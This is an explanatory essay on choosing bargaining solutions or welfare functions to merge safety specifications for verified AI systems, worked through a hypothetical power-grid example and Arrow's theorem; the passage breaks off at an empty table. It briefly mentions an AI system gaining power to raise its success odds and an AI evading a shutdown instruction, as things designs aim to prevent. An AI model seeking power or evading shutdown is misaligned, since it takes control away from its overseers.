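# Choosing a bargaining solution or welfare function to aggregate AI safety specifications

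## What has to be merged, and the four rules in brief

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome when several parties could all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. A welfare function combines the parties' scores for each outcome into one overall score, and the outcome with the highest overall score is chosen. Economists developed both ideas around the middle of the twentieth century, with wages, trade and public policy in mind. They matter to AI safety because some proposed designs depend on a written statement of what an AI system must achieve or avoid, and the people the system affects seldom want the same statement.

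*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls these designs guaranteed safe AI and defines them by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies checkable evidence that the system meets the specification within the model. The best evidence is a formal proof, but a proven upper bound on the probability of failure also counts, as do some estimates that provably converge as computing time grows. Ordinary testing does not meet this standard, because testers can miss failures.

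*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, lists balancing an electricity grid among the likely early demonstrations. Suppose an AI system decides hour by hour which power stations run. The world model would cover demand, weather, the stations, the wires and the river that cools the stations. A specification might cap the yearly probability of a power cut at a hospital. The verifier would then look for a proof that a policy, meaning a complete rule for how the AI system acts, stays within the cap. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the resulting certificates as arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

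Such a guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven to meet the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and an ε of one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 0.964 after a year.

### Where the parties disagree

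People can disagree about any of the three parts, but disagreements about the verifier and the world model tend to get resolved. Checking a proof is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, however long it took to find the proof. The world model makes factual claims, which experts can audit and data can contradict, and it can represent any remaining uncertainty explicitly. Disagreements about the specification are harder to resolve because they can involve value judgments that no measurement settles, such as how much river heating a secure hospital supply is worth.

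*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, draws much the same distinction in systems engineering terms, between verification, which checks whether the system was built right, and validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. It treats disagreement between stakeholders as a specification problem and calls it "fundamentally unsolvable", but adds that institutions such as voting manage it in ways people accept. That seems right if a solution has to please everyone, but a rule for choosing doesn't have to.

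The division between facts and wishes is imperfect. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, so if a party adds a requirement about fish, the modellers must add fish to the model. Still, the design narrows the argument mostly to what the specification should require, because parties who distrust one another can each check the same certificate, much as distrustful states can verify compliance with a nuclear treaty.

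Some of that argument is about goals and some is about thresholds. The 2026 paper *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* gives the example of a system that filters job applications. Stakeholders consent to the filter only if it shows sufficiently low bias, but they may disagree about what threshold is acceptable, so they could all share the goal and still want different specifications.

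Joining all the requirements with "and" works if some policy meets every one of them. If none does, the verifier rejects every policy, and the joint specification doesn't indicate which requirement to relax or by how much.

A merging rule therefore needs more detail than pass or fail. Its input is a table with a row for each verified policy and a column for each party, and each cell holds that party's evaluation of that policy. It returns one policy, or a lottery over policies, which picks one at random with stated chances. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies a similar set-up, in which each stakeholder scores candidate deployments on a private scale and the output is also a lottery. Stakeholders say only whether a proposal meets their own minimum, and the goal is to find a lottery they all accept or prove that none exists. If many lotteries meet every minimum,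 though, the minimums don't determine which one to choose. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which ARIA funded, also approaches the problem through collective consent, so it is closer to the rules that define a set of permitted options than to those that pick one.

ARIA has asked for the second kind explicitly. Dalrymple's thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI agent act only within agreed and verified limits, and asked the programme's social scientists to suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals that followed, offered £3.4 million for work on this and related questions. It asked which solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in goals, risk tolerances and preferences, and how to find a policy that implements the chosen solution in a reasonable number of iterations. In the second version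 of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely and redirected the programme towards verification tools, with cybersecurity as the initial application. Ammann still lists the bargaining question as open, and extends it to cases where nobody has full information about the parties' preferences.

### The two-party diagram

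The numbers in the table need a meaning before any rule can use them. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took his from the theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out a few years earlier. The theory starts from a party's choices and makes some assumptions about them:

- The party can rank any two prospects, including lotteries, or call them equally good.
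- If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- In that case, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
- Replacing a prospect inside a lottery with an equally good one makes no difference to it.

Given these, we can assign every prospect a number, called its cardinal utility, so that the party always prefers the prospect with the higher number, and a lottery's number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their chances. The party's choices determine these utilities except for the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary. If u represents the choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature.

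In the hypothetical grid example, party 1 is a hospital trust and party 2 is a river regulator. The trust wants its electricity supply to run uninterrupted for a year. The regulator wants the river, which is warmed by the power stations' cooling water, to stay within a temperature limit for the year. Each cares only about its own requirement. Each party's utility is 1 if its requirement holds for the year and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the chance that the requirement holds.

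If the parties reach no agreement, the AI stays off and the grid runs as it does today. Present operation gives the hospital a 0.25 chance of an uninterrupted year and the regulator a 0.60 chance of a year without a breach. This pair, (0.25, 0.60), is the baseline, which the bargaining literature calls the disagreement point. Nash used the prospect of no cooperation as the baseline and set both utilities to zero there. Present operation is a natural baseline for an AI system. Dalrymple's thesis measured success against existing operations, and one of its sample specifications limits harm to people who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Other baselines are possible, though, and parties who do badly today have reason to object to this one.

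Three policies have passed verification. Policy A favours the river and gives (0.25, 0.90). Policy C favours the hospital's supply and gives (0.95, 0.60). Policy B gives (0.65, 0.80).

The policies can be plotted with the hospital's utility on the horizontal axis and the regulator's on the vertical axis. The baseline is at the bottom left, with A directly above it and C directly to its right. B is up and to the right, beyond the line from A to C. A lottery between two policies lies on the line between their points, so a coin toss between A and C gives (0.60, 0.75). Adding every lottery turns the four points into a solid four-sided region, the feasible set. Nash assumed that this set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Lotteries make this assumption reasonable. He also assumed that the set is compact (bounded, and including its own edges), which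 ensures that a best point exists. A bargaining rule uses only the region and the baseline. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes the problem as a pair, a set of utilities and a disagreement point.

A party's gain is its utility minus its baseline utility. At B the hospital gains 0.40 and the regulator 0.20. The coin toss between A and C gives them 0.35 and 0.15, so B is better for both. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when making one party better off would make another worse off. In the diagram, the Pareto-optimal outcomes form the upper right edge, which runs from A to B and then to C. From A to B, the regulator's gain falls by 0.10 and the hospital's rises by 0.40. From B to C, the regulator's gain falls by 0.20 and the hospital's rises by 0.30.

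The ideal point lists the most that each party could get without pushing anyone below the baseline. Here it is (0.95, 0.90), well outside the feasible region. If a joint specification required 0.95 for the hospital and 0.90 for the regulator, the verifier could not approve anything.

### Four rules, four systems

Pareto-optimality narrows the choice to the edge and says nothing about where on it to stop. For that the parties need a rule. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two utilities at an outcome, d₁ and d₂ for the baseline, and m₁ and m₂ for the ideal point. The four main candidates are then:

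- Utilitarian: make u₁ + u₂ as large as possible.
- Nash: make (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) as large as possible, with neither party below its baseline.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: set (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) equal to (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂), and make that common fraction as large as possible.
- Egalitarian: set u₁ − d₁ equal to u₂ − d₂, and make that common gain as large as possible.

Applied to the grid, they give the following.

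| Rule | Policy or lottery | Hospital trust: chance of no interruption | River regulator: chance of no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | C | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Nash | B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | B with chance about 0.913, otherwise C | about 0.676 | about 0.783 |
| Egalitarian | A with chance 0.4, otherwise B | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The four rules yield four different systems from the same proofs and parties. Under the utilitarian rule, the hospital's risk of an interruption in a given year falls from 75% to 5%, and the regulator is no better off than before the AI arrived. Under the egalitarian rule, the regulator's risk of a breach falls from 40% to 16%, while the hospital still faces roughly even odds of an interruption. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are close together with these numbers, but they can differ widely with a different feasible set.

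The hospital's 0.49 is its chance before the lottery is drawn. If the draw falls on A, the hospital is left with the 0.25 it has today, and the regulator takes the whole benefit. Nash accepted such outcomes and remarked that a fair bargain might consist of letting chance decide who gains. A hospital's managers might not defend such an agreement after losing the draw.

All four results are mathematically correct. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that aggregation methods such as equal weighting, consensus and maximising the welfare of the worst-off encode different normative priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the method itself may need participatory or institutional justification. Dalrymple named the Nash rule in the Open Agency Architecture, an earlier outline for a system of this kind, but the table alone gives no reason to prefer it to the other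 three.

Finding such a reason takes several decisions, and their order matters. The parties must first encode their requirements as utilities. Every rule takes those numbers as given, so a careless encoding will spoil the result under any of them. Next they must decide which comparisons between parties to allow. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both count an extra 0.10 for the hospital as equal to an extra 0.10 for the regulator. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't need that judgement, so parties who refuse to make it are left with those two. After these two decisions, the parties can compare the remaining rules by their properties and test them, both on cases with many parties and against what people accept as fair. Agreeing on a rule comes last and is awkward, because by then each party can work out which rule suits it. The hospital trust will argue for the utilitarian rule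 and the river regulator for the egalitarian one.

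## Turning safety requirements into numbers a rule can use

In the grid example, each party's utility is the chance that its requirement holds for the year. If a party cares only about whether its requirement holds, expected-utility theory allows no other utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Such a party considers all years in which the requirement holds equally good and all years in which it fails equally bad, so a policy that meets the requirement with chance p is a lottery with two outcomes. If "holds" is worth 1 and "fails" is worth 0, the policy's expected utility is p.

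Attitudes to risk also don't affect the utilities for a yes/no requirement. Someone who prefers a sure £1,000 to a coin toss for £2,000 has a utility curve that flattens as the money increases. A yes/no requirement has only two outcomes, and a curve needs at least three points to bend, so a cautious hospital trust and a risk-tolerant one have the same utilities. Experimenters rely on this when they pay subjects in lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of cash.

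Verification software can already compute such chances for several requirements together. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) studied models in which a controller's choices and chance together determine what happens next. In their small example, each of three actions has a pair of chances of reaching two goals, (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), and randomising between the actions can give any weighted average of these pairs. If the user sets a required chance for each goal, their algorithm finds a strategy that meets them all or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the model. Listing every corner of the Pareto-optimal edge can take much longer, but computing a close approximation is feasible.

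### Several requirements and degrees of success

Suppose the trust also wants its backup generators to stay within their fuel allowance. If it counts anything less than both as failure, "both hold" is a single yes/no requirement, but the verifier must compute its chance directly, because two requirements that each hold with chance 0.9 could hold together with any chance from 0.8 to 0.9. Optimising the requirements one at a time can fail too. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes one such verification tool, gives the example of limits on time and energy. The fastest strategy may use too much energy, and the one that uses the least energy may take too long, so neither would meet the combined requirement.

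If the trust values partial success, there are four outcomes to score. Let "neither" be 0 and "both" be 1. The trust can place the other two by comparing lotteries. If an uninterrupted supply alone is exactly as good to it as a 0.85 chance of both (and otherwise neither), that outcome has utility 0.85. Suppose that fuel alone comes to 0.05. The utility of a policy is then

0.85 × P(supply) + 0.05 × P(fuel) + 0.10 × P(both).

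The last term disappears only if the two middle values add up to 1, meaning that each requirement is worth the same whether or not the other holds. Designers who weight and add the separate chances assume this, often without asking whether it is true.

The same questions work for harms of different severity. The trust could assign 0 to an outage that kills patients, 1 to an uninterrupted year, and, say, 0.97 to a brief outage that the generators cover. ARIA's call for proposals mentions another way to record severity, the societal risk curves used in nuclear energy and aviation, which plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. A limit based on such a curve sets a maximum frequency for each severity. It can restrict the feasible set, but it can't serve as a utility because it doesn't specify how many small accidents a party would accept to prevent a large one.

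Requirements about temperature or voltage can also be met or missed by different margins. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the river always stays below 25 °C". Each possible course of events, or trajectory, then gets a robustness score, which is positive if the statement holds, negative if it fails, and further from zero the wider the margin. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends this scoring to a more expressive language. A comparison scores the difference between its two sides, "not" flips the sign, and "or" takes the larger of two scores. It follows that "and" takes the smaller, and "always" takes the lowest score over the whole period. For the river requirement, a year with a peak of 24.2 °C scores 0.8, and a year with a peak of 25.3 °C scores −0.3.

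This score can't simply serve as the party's utility. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) emphasises that a random trajectory has a random score, so someone must decide how to summarise it, and that the average is a poor choice. Suppose one policy keeps the river's peak at 24.5 °C every year, and another produces a peak of 22 °C in half the years and 26 °C in the other half. The average scores are 0.5 and 1.0, so the average ranks the second policy higher even though it breaks the limit in half the years. A regulator who cares only about breaches should use the chance of no breach. One who also cares about the margin should assign utilities to the peak temperatures by comparing lotteries, as the trust did, and the regulator's attitude to risk then matters again.

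Robustness scores still help test how far to trust a probability. Renganathan shows that the chance of satisfaction is sensitive to small disturbances when much of the probability lies close to the boundary, where the score is near zero. If most of a policy's good years peak at 24.9 °C, a world model that is wrong by a fifth of a degree could badly overstate the regulator's utility.

Units cause more trouble when one party has several graded requirements. Chalupa and colleagues note that a formula combining signals with different physical units compares incompatible quantities. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot whose position, on a scale from 0 to 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery, on a scale from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the joint score is 1 whether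 the battery is at 31 or at 100. Dividing each score by the range of its scale helps, because the battery then affects the joint score whenever it is below 40. But if the designer had set the battery's range to 200, the cut-off would be 50, so choosing the range amounts to choosing a weight.

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) shows how arbitrary raw scores can be. For signals that typically stay between −3 and 3, the requirements "at least 10" and "at least 10 million" are equivalent because both fail, yet their scores differ by orders of magnitude. The paper maps every score into the range from −1 to 1. This stops extreme values from dominating, but the shape of the mapping function is another assumption about preferences.

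### One score for every trajectory

ARIA's call also asked for ways to combine reach-avoid specifications, which require a system to reach some states while avoiding others, into a single function that scores trajectories. This is reasonable when the specifications all come from one party. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) adds importance weights to signal temporal logic, for cases where no policy can complete every task. The weights change the robustness scores but not whether a trajectory satisfies the specification. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method that learns the weights from stated preferences and scores "A and B" as the smaller of the two weighted scores.

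When such a formula combines different parties' scores, it is a merging rule. Adding the parties' scores on each trajectory and averaging over trajectories gives the sum of their expected utilities, which is the utilitarian rule. Rules that use the product or minimum of expected utilities can't be computed by averaging trajectory scores in this way. Suppose a coin toss chooses between a policy that satisfies only the trust and one that satisfies only the regulator. Each party has a 0.5 chance of being satisfied, so the product of their chances is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.5. But one party scores 0 on every trajectory, so a trajectory score built from the product or the minimum would average 0.

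A weighted sum can reproduce the Nash outcome if each party's weight is one divided by its gain at that outcome. In the grid example, the weights are 2.5 for the trust and 5 for the regulator, and policy B has the highest weighted sum. But these weights depend on the gains at B, so the designer has to solve the bargaining problem before writing the score. It's safer to keep one column per party until the parties have agreed on a rule.

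### Priorities that no finite number captures

The trust may say that no saving in fuel could justify a patient's death. Philosophers call this lexical priority. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) defines one moral requirement as lexically prior to another if violating the first once is worse than violating the second any number of times. If each violation of the second adds the same amount of harm, only an infinite penalty for violating the first can guarantee this.

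An infinite penalty makes every option that risks it equally bad, however small the risk and whatever the option's other effects. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three cures whose chances of a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive chance multiplied by an infinite penalty is infinite, so the three cures rank equally and the doctor may give any of them. Likewise, a verifier could lower the proven chance of a patient's death from one in five to one in a hundred million without changing the trust's utility.

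Absolute priority violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions, that some lottery between a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as a prospect in between. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) drop this assumption in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They want an AI system to obey a shutdown instruction whatever it could achieve by evading it, so they use a list of numbers that the system compares in order, with the shutdown instruction first and the task second. A list would also solve the doctor's problem, but the second number matters only when the first numbers tie, and calculated probabilities of death hardly ever tie exactly. The trust would therefore reject a policy that doubled the reliability of its supply but raised the chance of a death by one in a billion.

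If the priority applies only above a certain level of risk, two actions can each be permissible while doing both is forbidden, as Huemer (2010) objects in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of a death, and two AI systems on the grid each carry an independent risk of 0.8%. Each passes, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6%, which is over the limit. Huemer argues that the alternatives are no better, because almost everything is forbidden if any risk at all triggers the priority, and the priority never applies if only certainty triggers it. Smith's own proposal combines lists of utilities with risks small enough to ignore, but it identifies those risks by how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable, which is hard to use with a verifier that calculates probabilities.

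For bargaining, I would be tempted by none of these as a utility; a limit on the feasible set is more workable.

The parties remove every policy whose proven chance of a death exceeds an agreed limit, then bargain over the rest with ordinary utilities. Huemer's objection still affects how they set the limit, which should cover all the AI systems on the grid together, with each system allotted a share.

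Whoever sets the limit has a lot of power, because nobody can bargain for a policy the limit excludes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests voting on which metrics to limit, then choosing the numbers with median-based procedures, because these reduce the influence of outliers and strategic votes. How to choose metrics and numbers together is an open problem, and a median is little help when there are only two parties.

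### Minimum demands and caps

Parties may also set minimums for their own requirements. Suppose that the trust and the regulator both demand a chance of at least 0.70. Policies A and B give the trust too little, and C gives the regulator too little, so no single policy satisfies both. A lottery that picks B five times in six and C once in six does:

- Trust: 5/6 × 0.65 + 1/6 × 0.95 = 0.70
- Regulator: 5/6 × 0.80 + 1/6 × 0.60 ≈ 0.767

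Any lottery between B and C passes if C's chance is between one in six and one in two, provided the parties check their minimums before the draw. After the draw, the grid runs on either B, which leaves the trust at 0.65, or C, which leaves the regulator at 0.60. Either result leaves one party below its minimum, so no lottery passes if they check afterwards.

The parties could alternate between policies instead of drawing one for the whole year. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* gives the example of sending 90% of traffic to a high-performance but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. On the grid, running C one day in five and B on the other days would give about (0.701, 0.755), which puts both parties above 0.70. This assumes that each day's risks are independent and the same all year. Heatwaves last longer than a day, so the risks are not independent, and the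 verifier would have to check the alternating policy separately.

A minimum such as the trust's 0.70 makes more sense as the point below which a party would reject a deal than as a measure of utility. If the trust cares only about whether its supply is interrupted, it should prefer a 0.69 chance of uninterrupted supply to a 0.25 chance, even though both fail its test. When no lottery meets every minimum, the same paper recommends changing the menu, for example by adding mitigations, because further searching won't find a compromise.

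A rule can also limit how high a score can go. *A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposes that an AI system's score should be bounded or binary, should cover whole trajectories so that a good outcome doesn't always justify how the system reached it, and should stop rising once the probability of success reaches a reasonable level, such as 98%. Without a cap, an AI system in an uncertain world can always raise its score by gaining more power to make success slightly more likely.

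A cap on the success chance is inconsistent with expected utility if it is meant to describe what a party wants. Suppose the cap is 0.98 and a coin toss decides between a policy with a success chance of 1 and one with 0.96. The overall chance is 0.98, which the cap leaves unchanged. Capping each policy first gives scores of 0.98 and 0.96, which average 0.97. A cardinal utility would give the same answer both ways. The cap is better understood as a limit on what the AI system pursues. The parties can bargain with uncapped chances and then write the agreed ones into the specification as targets, so that the system gets no credit for exceeding them.

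### Rare failures

Small failure probabilities raise a different difficulty. Suppose a requirement currently fails in 1% of years, and we compare two improvements on two scales. One scale is logarithmic, and its score counts how many factors of ten the failure rate is below 1.

| Yearly chance of failure | Gain in chance of success | Logarithmic score | Gain in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
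| 1 in 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009999 | 6 | 4 |

On the linear scale, the modest improvement achieves 90% of the larger one's gain. Changing the unit doesn't alter this ratio, since it multiplies both gains equally. Safety engineers may find the ratio absurd and prefer the logarithmic scale, on which the larger improvement is worth four times as much as the modest one.

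But the scales also imply different choices between lotteries. Suppose the party can have either a sure failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or a gamble between 1 in 1,000,000 and the present 1 in 100. With linear utility, it takes the gamble only if the chance of the better rate is above about 90%. With logarithmic utility, a 25% chance makes the two options equally good. At that chance, the gamble has an overall failure rate of about 0.75%, more than seven times the sure rate, so a party that only wants to avoid failure would reject it. The logarithmic scale also gives an infinite score to a policy that never fails.

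If the last 0.000999 matters a great deal, the party can express this without a logarithm by stating how bad failure is compared with its other losses. Suppose a failure is 1,000 times as bad for it as losing some convenience for a year. Then cutting the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 is worth about as much as keeping that convenience for a year. However, the accuracy of the world model limits how much such improvements help. With the daily error of one in ten thousand from the earlier example, the guaranteed chance of success in the real world rises only from about 0.963 to 0.964.

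### When the verifier returns a bound

So far each policy has come with an exact probability. Dalrymple's programme thesis proposes only a proven upper limit on the chance of violating the specification, which implies a lower bound on the chance of meeting it. A low bound may mean that the policy is bad or that the proof is loose. If the regulator's requirement is harder to prove than the trust's, the table will make the regulator look worse off than it is, and more computing time could tighten the bounds and change the bargain even if the policies stay the same.

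A guaranteed gain is the policy's lower bound minus the baseline's upper bound. Suppose that policy B gives the trust a proven chance of at least 0.60, and that today's chance, the baseline, is between 0.22 and 0.28. The guaranteed gain is 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32. Subtracting the baseline's lower bound instead would give 0.38, which nobody has proved.

The thesis allows for unknowns to which nobody can assign probabilities, and its verifier may assume the worst about them. This also affects the value of a lottery between policies. If one policy gives the trust a 0.5 chance in a dry year and 0.9 in a wet one, and another gives the reverse, the worst case for each is 0.5. A coin toss between them gives 0.7 in either kind of year, so its worst case is 0.7. In general, a lottery's worst-case value is at least the average of its parts' worst-case values, because the parts can have different worst scenarios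 but the lottery is evaluated under a single one.

The average of the proven bounds is therefore a safe value for a lottery, but it may be pessimistic, so the parties may gain by asking the verifier to analyse the lottery directly. This advantage disappears if the scenario can depend on the result of the draw. For example, a saboteur who learns which policy won can choose the worst scenario for that policy, which brings the value of the coin toss back to 0.5.

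### Checking the encoding

Even experts can encode preferences badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed scoring functions from 19 publications on self-driving cars. One of their checks compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Any reasonable group would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions the researchers could test scored the crash higher.

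Their more demanding check measures how much risk a function tolerates by finding the collision rate at which it scores driving and staying parked equally. Even for the most cautious of the nine functions, that rate was 2,000 times their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

The grid's parties can test their own numbers in this way. The trust's utilities imply that it is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 4/7 chance of C and otherwise A, since both have an expected utility of 0.65. If its managers would insist on a 90% chance of C before giving up B, they care about something besides the chance of an uninterrupted year, perhaps the length of the interruptions. The encoding then needs another outcome.

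Knox and colleagues also recommend looking for outcomes that the function omits or counts twice. A regulator that scored both river temperature and fish killed by warm water could count the same harm twice. They also warn against rewarding methods instead of results. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the middle of its lane. On the grid, the equivalent would be a bonus for running the generators that the trust has most confidence in, even on days when other generators would be safer for its patients.

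## Arrow's theorem and the comparisons a rule may make

Once each party has a column of utilities, the next decision is which comparisons a rule may make. It could use only the order of the numbers within each column, or it could also use the sizes of the gaps between them, or even compare gaps in different columns. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule that uses only the order can't meet all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

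Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose a consumer group that wants low bills joins the trust and the regulator, and the designers offer three new policies. P keeps spare power stations running, which is the most reliable option and the worst for the river. Q buys power from outside the region, which keeps the river coolest and costs the most. R runs as few stations as possible, which is cheapest and least reliable.

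| Party | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trust | P | Q | R |
| River regulator | Q | R | P |
| Consumer group | R | P | Q |

Two of the three parties prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Whichever policy the grid adopts, a majority prefers another.

### The theorem and its proof

Arrow considered methods that turn the rankings of two or more parties, over three or more options, into one social ranking. He asked for five things:

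- The method works whatever rankings the parties submit.
- The social ranking covers every pair of options, with ties allowed, and is transitive: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- If every party prefers X to Y, the social ranking puts X above Y.
- The social ranking of X and Y depends only on how each party ranks X and Y. This is Arrow's independence.
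- No party is a dictator, whose every strict preference becomes the social preference whatever the others want.

No method for a finite number of parties meets all five. Majority voting fails only on transitivity.

The proof uses little more than the table above. A group is decisive if the social ranking places one option above another whenever all the group's members do. By the third condition, the group of all parties is decisive. The proof shrinks this group, keeping it decisive, until one party is left.

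The first step of the proof shows that a party who prevails on one pair against everyone else prevails on every pair. Suppose the trust gets P ranked above R when all the others prefer R. Now suppose the trust's order is P, R, Q and everyone else puts R above both P and Q. The social ranking puts P above R because the trust prevails on that pair, and R above Q because everyone agrees. Transitivity then puts P above Q, however the others rank those two. Independence implies that the trust gets P above Q whenever it prefers P to Q. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, and the same reasoning works for a group.

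Next, suppose the trust and the regulator are decisive together, with the preferences in the table. Both prefer Q to R, so the social ranking puts Q above R. If it also puts P above R, the trust is a dictator, because it has prevailed alone against the other two, who prefer R to P. Otherwise R ranks at least as high as P, so Q ranks above P. Only the regulator prefers Q to P, so the regulator is a dictator. The same argument shows that any decisive group of two or more, starting with the group of everyone, contains a smaller decisive group.

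Methods that parties might use violate one of the five conditions. The Borda count, a voting method, violates independence. With three options, it awards two points for each first place and one for each second. In the table, all three policies tie with three points each. If the trust swaps Q and R, Q drops to two points and falls below P, although no party has changed how it ranks P against Q.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences and Pairwise Utilitarianism* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives up transitivity instead. A best lottery over policies can exist even if the social preference is cyclic, and for the table the method picks each policy with probability one third. But the method treats all parties equally only if each of them judges lotteries solely by which is more likely to give the better result. Such a party would be indifferent between policy B and a coin toss between A and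 C, since B is better than the toss's result half the time and worse half the time. The trust in the grid example isn't indifferent, because B gives it a 0.65 chance of an uninterrupted year and the toss gives it 0.60.

### Why cardinal utilities do not help on their own

Arrow's parties submit rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem also applies to parties with cardinal utilities, like those in the grid, if two requirements hold. The social ranking of two options must depend only on the parties' utilities for those two, and changing the zero or unit of any one party's utility must not affect it.

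The trust's utilities for A and C are 0.25 and 0.95. Dividing all its utilities by 70 shrinks the gap from 0.70 to 0.01 but represents the same choices between lotteries. If a rule can use only these two numbers and must give the same answer in both cases, it can use their order but not the size of the gap, so Arrow's theorem applies again. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) quotes a comment by Sen to the same effect, that cardinality alone does not seem to solve the problem.

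A third option, B, would give the gap between A and C some meaning. For the trust, B lies 4/7 of the way from A to C, and changing the zero or unit of its utility scale doesn't alter that fraction. But a rule that satisfies independence cannot use the fraction when ranking A against C.

Sen's proof lets parties have any utilities. Expected-utility theory restricts the utilities of lotteries, so the theorem might fail under that restriction. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that it would still hold. Schmeidler and Kalai's *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977) proved this for four or more options, assuming that the social ranking also follows expected utility and meets a continuity condition. The paper reported that the result fails without continuity, but according to Brandl and Brandt, Hylland's 1980 comment on it, also titled *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*,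 pointed out that continuity isn't needed. The disagreement matters little for the grid, because its designers would want continuity anyway, since proven chances shift slightly whenever the verifier tightens a bound.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers lotteries over as few as three outcomes and doesn't require the social ranking to follow expected utility. But it applies independence to every pair of lotteries, whereas Schmeidler and Kalai needed it only for whole sets of options and the lotteries over them. Together, these results show that better measurement of each party's own preferences will not be enough. A rule also needs either some comparison between parties or information beyond the two options it is ranking, such as the baseline or the rest of the menu.

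### A ladder of information

Economists classify rules by which changes to the utilities leave the result the same. The more changes that leave it the same, the less information the rule uses.

| Information used | Changes that make no difference | What a rule can compare between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks only | Any new numbers in the same order, for each party separately | No utilities |
| Cardinal utilities, not comparable | A new zero and a new unit for each party separately | Fractions of each party's own range |
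| Comparable units | A new zero for each party, one new unit for all | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Comparable levels | Any order-preserving renumbering, the same for all | Who is better off |

Majority voting and the Borda count use only ranks. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian rules use cardinal utilities without comparable units. The utilitarian rule needs comparable units because it weighs one party's gain against another's loss. Mongin notes that this is the weakest standard comparability assumption that avoids a dictator while keeping Arrow's independence condition. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, with comparable units, adding up utilities is the only rule that satisfies independence, the Pareto condition and equal treatment of the parties.

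The egalitarian rule as defined here equalises gains over the baseline, so it needs only comparable units. Moving one party's zero shifts its baseline and its outcome by the same amount, so its gain doesn't change. By contrast, a rule that helps whoever has the lowest utility needs comparable levels. On the grid, that rule would pick B with chance 0.7 and C with chance 0.3, which gives each party a 0.74 chance. The egalitarian rule gives (0.49, 0.84), which is much better for the regulator, who starts from a higher baseline.

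As Baccelli points out, neither kind of information in the last two rows contains the other, so the rows are not really successive rungs. For example, the parties might agree that the trust is worse off today without knowing whether 0.10 means more to the trust than to the regulator.

### The scale test

We can test which rules depend on comparable units by multiplying all the regulator's utilities by five and applying each rule again. If the regulator's unit is arbitrary, this rescaling changes nothing of substance. The results below are in the original probabilities, with the trust's first.

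| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
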